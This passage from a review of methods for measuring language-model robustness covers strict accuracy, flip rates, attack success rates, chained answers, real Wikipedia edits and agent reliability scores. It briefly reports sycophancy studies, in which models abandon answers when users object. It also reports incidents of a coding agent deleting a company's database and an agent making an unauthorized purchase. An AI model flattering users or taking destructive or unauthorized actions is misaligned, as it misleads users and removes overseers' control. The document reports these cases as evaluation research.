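Strict accuracy tends to agree with ordinary accuracy partly because it is clean accuracy multiplied by retention. If one model has twice the clean accuracy of another, it has to lose more than half of its correct answers before the other can overtake it. In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a benchmark of questions about different cultures, GPT-4o ranked first, Qwen2.5-VL-32B second and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B third by accuracy on the original questions. The order was the same when the models had to answer both a reworded question and an image version of it correctly.

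Other alterations can change the ranking of systems more than paraphrasing does. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites earlier research in which changing a prompt's format affected model rankings. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured how often eleven models changed an answer after a user objected to it. The ranking when the user asserted the opposite answer was almost unrelated to the ranking when the user only expressed doubt. Both rankings came from a per-question method, so they differed because of the type of objection.

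### Correlations that mix easy and hard tests

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that robustness mostly follows from being good at a task, so researchers may not need to study it separately as much. They tested nine models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each question had 24 versions, which differed in wording, worked examples, temperature or added random text. A model was consistent on a question if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency.

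That figure covers every combination of model and dataset, so much of it probably reflects the difference between easy and hard datasets. Models are both less accurate and less consistent on hard questions. The figure isn't evidence that, on a single dataset, the more accurate models are also the more consistent ones. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b was consistent on 78% of the questions and gpt-oss-20b on only 56%, although their accuracy differed by just one point. On IMDB, where models classify film reviews as positive or negative, every model scored between 95% and 97% accuracy, while consistency ranged from 81% to 94%. Some of the inconsistency may be due to chance, since the versions included different temperatures.

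*Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (Goliakova, Renard and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation, because its correlations pool different tasks. It gave ten small models multiple-choice questions from 17 tasks, with the options in every possible order, and recorded the share of questions that got more than one answer. Ordinary accuracy on the original order was strongly related to this share, but strict accuracy calculated from only a few of the orders predicted it better, with an R² above 0.9. Strict accuracy can therefore substitute for trying every order, and it needs fewer model runs.

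### Two models with the same flip rate

Two models can have the same flip rate and different drops in accuracy. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, report an apparent case. They tested four small models on 100 biomedical research questions, 100 medical exam questions and 100 tweets to classify by attitude toward COVID-19 vaccines. They then put a false health claim before each item, with a warning that the evidence didn't support it:

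| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with false claim | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 |
| **GPT-4.1-nano** | 66.0% | 58.0% | 8.0 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 60.0% | 54.0% | 6.0 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 57.7% | 45.3% | 12.4 |

The false claims didn't change how the models ranked by accuracy. But ranking them by how much their accuracy dropped puts Qwen ahead of GPT-4.1-nano, even though both measures are aggregate.

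Qwen and GPT-4.1-nano both had a flip rate of about 19.5%, meaning that each changed its answer on around 58 of 300 items. Zhao and Yang infer that GPT-4.1-nano changed more correct answers, while Qwen more often moved from one wrong answer to another. Qwen had 18 fewer correct answers after the alteration, so between 18 and 38 of its correct answers could have become wrong. GPT-4.1-nano had 24 fewer, so its range is 24 to 41. Because these ranges overlap, the inference may be true, but the totals don't establish it.

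The difference between the drops is also only six answers, which could easily be due to chance. Most of Qwen's drop came from the tweets, which aren't questions. On the two sets of medical questions, Qwen gained one correct answer overall and GPT-4.1-nano lost 13. The gap between them is therefore larger for question answering than it is in the averages, although 200 questions are too few to be confident about it.

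### Each system has its own denominator

RAD and retention have the same weakness as the attack success rate (ASR). All three measure each system only on the questions it initially answered correctly, and those questions differ between systems.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, gives an extreme example of how much the choice of denominator can change a score. On one test of 1,000 questions, the scoring program could read only two of the model Gemma-4's answers, and both were correct. Its accuracy was 100% when measured over the readable answers but 0.2% over all the questions.

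A stronger system answers more hard questions correctly, but it may only narrowly prefer the right answer to some of them. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* found that models lose such narrowly preferred answers most often. A weaker system that gets those questions wrong from the start has no correct answers to lose on them, so it may score as more robust.

Suppose a weaker system answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. A stronger one answers the same 600 correctly and another 200 as well. After an alteration, they lose these answers:

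| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| **Lost from the shared 600** | 60 (10%) | 30 (5%) |
| **Lost from the other 200** | not applicable | 70 (35%) |
| **ASR** | 60/600 = 10% | 100/800 = 12.5% |
| **Strict accuracy** | 540/1,000 = 54% | 700/1,000 = 70% |

The weaker system has the lower ASR, but the stronger system loses half as many of the questions that both initially answered correctly, and it keeps 160 more correct answers in total.

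The bias can also go the other way. Some of a weak system's correct answers may be lucky guesses, which are easy to lose. In Faghih and colleagues' results for TruthfulQA, weaker models generally lost a larger share of their correct answers, from 5.8% for GPT-4.1 to 33.8% for Qwen 3 1.7B. We therefore can't tell from clean accuracy alone which system an ASR favors.

### Using a common set of questions

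In the example, limiting the ASR to the 600 shared questions gives a fair comparison, with 10% for the weaker system and 5% for the stronger one. But it leaves out the 200 questions that only the stronger system can answer, and that system loses 35% of those answers. Someone who buys it to ask harder questions would need to know that. It's better to report the ASR separately for the shared questions and for each system's other correct answers, along with strict accuracy, which uses all 1,000 questions for both systems.

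Published totals are sometimes enough to show whether unequal denominators could explain a reversal. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, RUBi answered 65.9% of the original color questions correctly and CSS answered 72.9%, so at least 38.7% of the questions must have been answered correctly by both. Multiplying RUBi's accuracy by its RAD shows that it lost its correct answer on about 23% of all the color questions. Even if all those losses were on the shared questions, RUBi kept its correct answer on at least 40% of them. CSS kept so few correct answers in total that it can't have kept more than 2% of those on the shared questions. These figures are approximate because the benchmark gives partial marks, but the gap is far too large for unequal denominators to explain.

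The difference on ordinary rephrasings was smaller. RUBi had a RAD of 77.7% and CSS 68.9%, but CSS answered more of the original questions correctly, 58.8% compared with 46.5%. Multiplying each system's two percentages again gives the share of questions it answered correctly in both versions, about 40.5% for CSS and 36.2% for RUBi. CSS could even have been more robust on the original questions that both systems answered correctly. RAD therefore ranks RUBi first for rephrasings and strict accuracy ranks CSS first, although both are per-question measures calculated from the same answers.

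A common set also shrinks with every system added, because a question drops out as soon as one system gets it wrong. The weakest system then largely determines which questions remain, and they tend to be easy ones. Smaller sets make real differences harder to detect. *JustLogic* (2025), a benchmark of deductive reasoning, compared eleven models, but one, OpenAI o1, had answered only 70 of the 1,050 questions. Of the 55 pairs of models, 35 differed significantly when compared on all the questions both had been given, but only 15 did on the 70 questions common to all eleven. The common set for an ASR would be even smaller, since it would include only questions that every model had answered correctly.

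## What does each method say about reliability in use?

The most useful measure depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and to whom. A system can be reliable enough for a company that counts total mistakes but too unreliable for a customer who needs one particular answer.

### Many separate questions

When many people each ask a question and every wrong answer does about the same harm, expected accuracy is the right measure. Suppose a service answers 10 million questions a day, one in ten contains a typo, and the system has the accuracies from the four-cell table, 80% on clean questions and 78% on altered ones. Its expected accuracy is

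0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 78% = 79.8%

The system therefore gives about 2,020,000 wrong answers a day, and typos add only a net 20,000 of them. Of the million people who make a typo, 70,000 lose a right answer and 50,000 gain one. A company that only wants fewer mistakes can ignore who gets the wrong answers, because that doesn't change the total.

Correlated failures make the daily number of failures less predictable but don't change its expected value. If the 10 million results are independent, the number will typically differ from its average by about 1,300. If people instead ask only 1,000 different questions, 10,000 times each, and everyone who asks the same question gets the same answer, the typical difference is about 127,000.

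Journalists have made a similar calculation for AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows above its search results. The AI company Oumi entered the SimpleQA questions as searches. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) reports that 85% of the summaries were correct with Google's Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3. Google handles over five trillion searches a year, and Chandler uses this figure to estimate about 225 billion false or misleading summaries. Nine percent of five trillion is 450 billion, so the estimate presumably assumes that about half of all searches produce a summary.

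The choice of questions is a bigger problem. Google objected that SimpleQA doesn't represent what people search for and that some of its reference answers are wrong. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on Google's corrected version. That answers the objection about wrong reference answers, but the corrected version is a selection of the same difficult factual questions, so it doesn't show how often AI Overviews are wrong about ordinary searches.

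### One costly answer, or the same answer twice

An average is less helpful to someone who can be badly hurt by a single mistake. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement discounts. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount after the trip. The customer bought a full-price ticket, but the airline refused the refund, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

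Strict accuracy suits such cases better because it counts a question as correct only if the system answers every wording correctly. Tail loss, the average drop in performance on the worst-affected questions, is also useful when a few severe failures matter more than many small ones.

Strict accuracy also suits a service that must treat the same request in the same way each time. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline assistant that approves a refund in three out of five identical requests. They score this kind of consistency from p, the share of runs in which the system succeeds at a task:

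outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

The score is 1 when all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.04 when three succeed. It equals one minus twice the noise floor, 2p(1 − p), where p is the success rate and the noise floor is how often two runs of the same input disagree. Five runs are too few for a precise estimate. A system that tossed a coin on every task would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

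Failures on different versions of one question are usually correlated. Models in the film-review test by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues gave the same answer to all 24 versions for 81% to 94% of the reviews. If errors had been independent, the figure would have been only 33% to 54% at the same accuracy. Still, 6% to 19% of the reviews got more than one answer, which may be too many for a service that decides refunds.

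### Chains of answers

Some tasks need several answers in a row, each of which depends on the one before. Zhang and colleagues warn that a change at one step can affect all the later decisions. Suppose a system answers ten such questions correctly, and each answer has a 97% chance of staying correct when the input is altered. If the failures are independent, the chance that the whole chain survives is

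0.97^10 = 0.737

About 26% of the chains break, although each step loses only 3% of its correct answers. For 95% of the chains to remain unbroken, each answer would need a 99.5% chance of staying correct.

The 97% is a retention rate, which can't be calculated from the change in accuracy. Suppose a system is 95% accurate at each step both before and after the alteration, and retains 97% of its correct answers. If the steps are independent, about 60% of ten-step chains succeed before the alteration and about 60% succeed after it, but 16% of the chains stop working and another 16% start working. Someone who relies on a particular chain might find it broken, even though a company that runs new chains every day wouldn't notice a change.

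Correlated failures can change the 74% considerably. If all ten answers fail together or not at all, 97% of the chains survive. If no chain ever has more than one failure, only 70% do. An intermediate case is probably more realistic, since the same irrelevant text may stay in a model's input throughout a task. Suppose the chance of keeping each answer is 99% in nine-tenths of the chains and 79% in the remaining, more difficult tenth. The average is still 97%, but 82% of the chains survive. Most of the failures come from the difficult chains, of which only 9% survive.

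Multiplying the probabilities can also underestimate reliability, because a system may correct an early mistake. Testing whole chains is therefore better when it is feasible.

### Hostile inputs and replacement systems

An attack success rate (ASR) is relevant when an opponent can write part of the input, such as an insurance claim or a web page that the system retrieves. Suppose 1,000 of the service's 10 million daily questions come from people trying to cause an error. The system would normally answer 800 of them correctly, so an ASR of 50% means 400 extra wrong answers. That is far fewer than the two million ordinary mistakes, but each one could lead an insurer to pay a fraudulent claim.

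The ASR should also reflect the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make. If attackers can keep trying without penalty, the relevant rate is the share of questions broken by at least one attempt. If the service blocks an account after one suspicious request, the success rate of a single attempt is more informative.

Someone replacing a working system needs to know which answers will change. The lower-precision cache described earlier changed over 3% of results with almost no effect on accuracy. The upgrade to AI Overviews raised accuracy from 85% to 91%. If both figures cover the same questions, between 6% and 24% of the results must have changed, and up to 9% of the questions could have gone from right to wrong. Oumi compared the two versions on shared questions, but it published totals and not the number of questions that went from right to wrong.

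The upgrade helped people who accept the answers without checking, but it made the answers harder to verify for people who check the sources. According to The Decoder, the linked sources did not support 37% of the correct answers before the upgrade and 56% after it. The share of summaries that were both correct and supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%.

### Real edits to Wikipedia

Most of the alterations described so far are artificial. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, used changes that people had made. Systems that look up information often rely on sources such as Wikipedia, which volunteers constantly revise. The researchers replaced each benchmark passage they could find in Wikipedia's editing history with the version that followed the next edit. They left the questions unchanged and kept only those whose reference answers still appeared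 in the passage.

They tested 42 models: sixteen small ones from the BERT family, four versions of the Flan-T5 model, and 22 larger language models. For the small models and Flan-T5, they used F1. An answer from a larger model counted as correct if it contained a reference answer. The table shows the change in score relative to the original score:

| Test | Models | Smallest drop or largest gain | Largest drop |
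|---|---|---|---|
| **SQuAD 1.1** | 16 small models | −0.2% | −1.0% |
| **SQuAD 2.0** | 16 small models | −0.4% | −1.5% |
| **BoolQ (yes-or-no questions)** | 11 language models | −3.1% | −5.3% |
| **HotpotQA (combining facts)** | 10 language models | −0.1% | −2.4% |
| **DROP (counting and arithmetic)** | 9 language models | +2.0% | −10.0% |
| **TyDi QA (factual questions)** | 9 language models | +3.2% | −9.1% |
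| **SQuAD 1.1, selected failures** | 22 language models | −6.4% | −16.7% |
| **SQuAD 2.0, selected failures** | 22 language models | −4.4% | −28.3% |

The last two rows come from "challenge sets", which the researchers built by searching for edits that made the small models fail. For each pair of passages, they used the direction of editing that caused more failures, so some of the "altered" passages are actually the older versions. They then kept only the questions on which the edit made at least one small model fail. The edits are real, but this selection makes the test an attack in the sense used here.

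The results still show that weaknesses found in small models carry over to larger ones that weren't used in the search. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on the first set. But Falcon-7B's relative drop of 28.3% isn't a forecast of what happens when Wikipedia changes. It looks large partly because the model started at only 32.8%, and the loss of 9.3 points was smaller than the 13.7 points Gemma-7B lost on the other set.

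On the full SQuAD 2.0 test, DistilBERT's score fell by 2.8% on questions answerable from the passage and rose by 1.7% on the others. These changes partly canceled out, so the overall drop was only 0.7%. On 384 questions, at least one of the sixteen small models lost its correct answer.

People classified the edits by purpose, such as correcting the style, adding information or vandalism. The mix of purposes was about the same whether models failed or stayed correct after the edit. The location of the edit mattered more. Among answerable questions, the edit left the sentence containing the answer unchanged in 71.5% of the cases where every small model stayed correct, but in only 34.5% of those where at least one failed.

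Ordinary editing can also create distractions much like those Jia and Liang added on purpose. One passage listed business leaders who had studied at the University of Chicago, including Jon Corzine, a former CEO of Goldman Sachs. A revised version added other people from the same bank. When asked which Goldman Sachs CEO had studied at the university, GPT-3.5 Turbo named Corzine when given the original passage but a former chief operating officer when given the revised one.

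The researchers also compared real edits with sixteen artificial alterations, including typos, deleted words and paraphrases. On SQuAD 1.1, real edits lowered DistilBERT's F1 by 0.6%, while the artificial alterations lowered it by 1.3% to 28.3%. A test that used only artificial alterations at these strengths would have overstated the effect of real editing on this model.

Real edits also produced fewer faulty items. People checked 210 altered questions that small models had failed, and answered 86% of them correctly. Of the 29 they got wrong, 26 were unanswerable questions that might have misled them even with the original passage. For the artificial alterations, people correctly answered between 28% and 74% of the failed questions they checked, depending on the method. The comparison isn't exact, because those failures came from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of the small models.

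Artificial alterations can still be useful for training. When Wu and colleagues retrained small models on them, the models generally became more robust to real edits, sometimes more so than after training on real edits. Including two examples in larger models' prompts had mixed results. It reduced Mistral-7B's drop on the first challenge set from 13.2% to 6.7%, but increased the smallest Qwen model's from 13.0% to 22.4%.

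### Should researchers publish every result?

Most of the measures above require the result for each question. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should publish these results along with descriptions of the test items. They also want benchmarks that vary important features systematically, and scores broken down by those features. They cite an earlier finding that only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results.

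They mainly argue that an average can hide who is affected. One system that classified faces as male or female was 90% accurate overall but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin, compared with 0.8% of men with lighter skin. In another case, an AI system was better overall than six radiologists at detecting breast cancer, but it missed some cancers that all six found. A hospital could use that information to decide how to combine the system with its doctors.

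*The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examines 19 benchmarks and finds that some overall scores depend heavily on a few overrepresented subjects. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* introduces a public archive of 10 million model responses to 155,000 test items, which suggests that publishing individual results is practical.

Storing results takes little effort, but measuring the reliability of each question requires many answers. Zhang and colleagues needed 40 answers per question from each model, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues generated about 130,000 answers to test nine models on 600 questions. If a researcher can collect only 4,000 answers from a system that is about 80% accurate, asking 4,000 different questions once each gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points. Asking 100 questions 40 times each shows which of them are unstable, but the margin of error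 for overall accuracy could be nearly 8 points.

Small groups of questions have the same problem. If a system answers 90% of 50 questions correctly, the margin of error is about 8 points, so some groups will look unusually weak by chance. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using larger and more varied tests, choosing the important features in advance, and correcting for the number of comparisons. They also note that labeling items takes work and that privacy sometimes prevents publication.

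Another advantage of an average is that it represents all users, if the questions are a fair sample of theirs. A company that fixes only the worst failures may be working on questions that almost nobody asks. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues go further and argue that very high accuracy on a task is itself a sign that a model is ready for use. This is reasonable when occasional mistakes are tolerable, but less so for a service that decides refunds.

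### Reliability scores for AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues combine both kinds of measure. They tested 15 models as agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks, on 165 research questions and 26 simulated airline service tasks. The airline benchmark originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them. They ran each model five times on every task, and also tested it with five paraphrases of each instruction, simulated tool failures and changes in data formats.

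The study uses twelve measures, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success, which matters because users can check doubtful answers if the agent identifies them. Consistency compares repeated runs of the same task, but robustness is an aggregate measure. It equals one minus the performance drop rate (PDR) and counts any gain in accuracy as no change.

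Most models scored close to 1 for robustness when tools failed or data formats changed, but their scores differed more when the researchers paraphrased the instructions. In this measure, tasks that a model newly fails cancel out tasks that it newly solves, so a model could score close to 1 even if its results on individual tasks changed.

Accuracy rose steadily over about two years of model releases, but the combined reliability score improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability needs attention separately from accuracy, especially when no person checks the result. For example, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it acts alone.

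### Evidence from deployed systems

Little published evidence shows that any of these measures predicts failures in deployed systems. Most studies compare one benchmark result with another. Lunardi and colleagues, for example, raise the question of real-world use but test it with paraphrased benchmarks. RAD helped predict accuracy under a new kind of alteration, but the questions came from the same benchmark. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) finds that medical models with similar leaderboard scores respond very differently to missing information and changed formats, but this evidence also comes from laboratory tests.

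Rabanser and colleagues come closer to assessing reliability in use by examining three real failures: a coding agent that deleted a company's database, an agent that made an unauthorized purchase, and a New York City chatbot that gave illegal business advice. They match each failure to measures that they think would have given a warning. For the deleted database, they suggest testing whether the agent still obeyed reworded versions of the instruction not to delete it. The matches are plausible, but they made them after the failures and didn't test the systems involved. They also don't show how many systems with poor scores never had a serious failure.

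Oumi tested a live service, but it used benchmark questions and had no robustness score to compare with the result. Wu and colleagues used real edits, but they didn't observe anyone receiving a wrong answer because of an edit.

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that they can't calculate this for AI agents because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, which tasks the agents will meet or under what conditions they will work. Failure is easier to define for factual questions, but the mix of questions and alterations is still usually unknown. A direct test would be to measure the robustness of several systems before release, then grade a random sample of their users' real questions and check whether the more robust systems made fewer mistakes.
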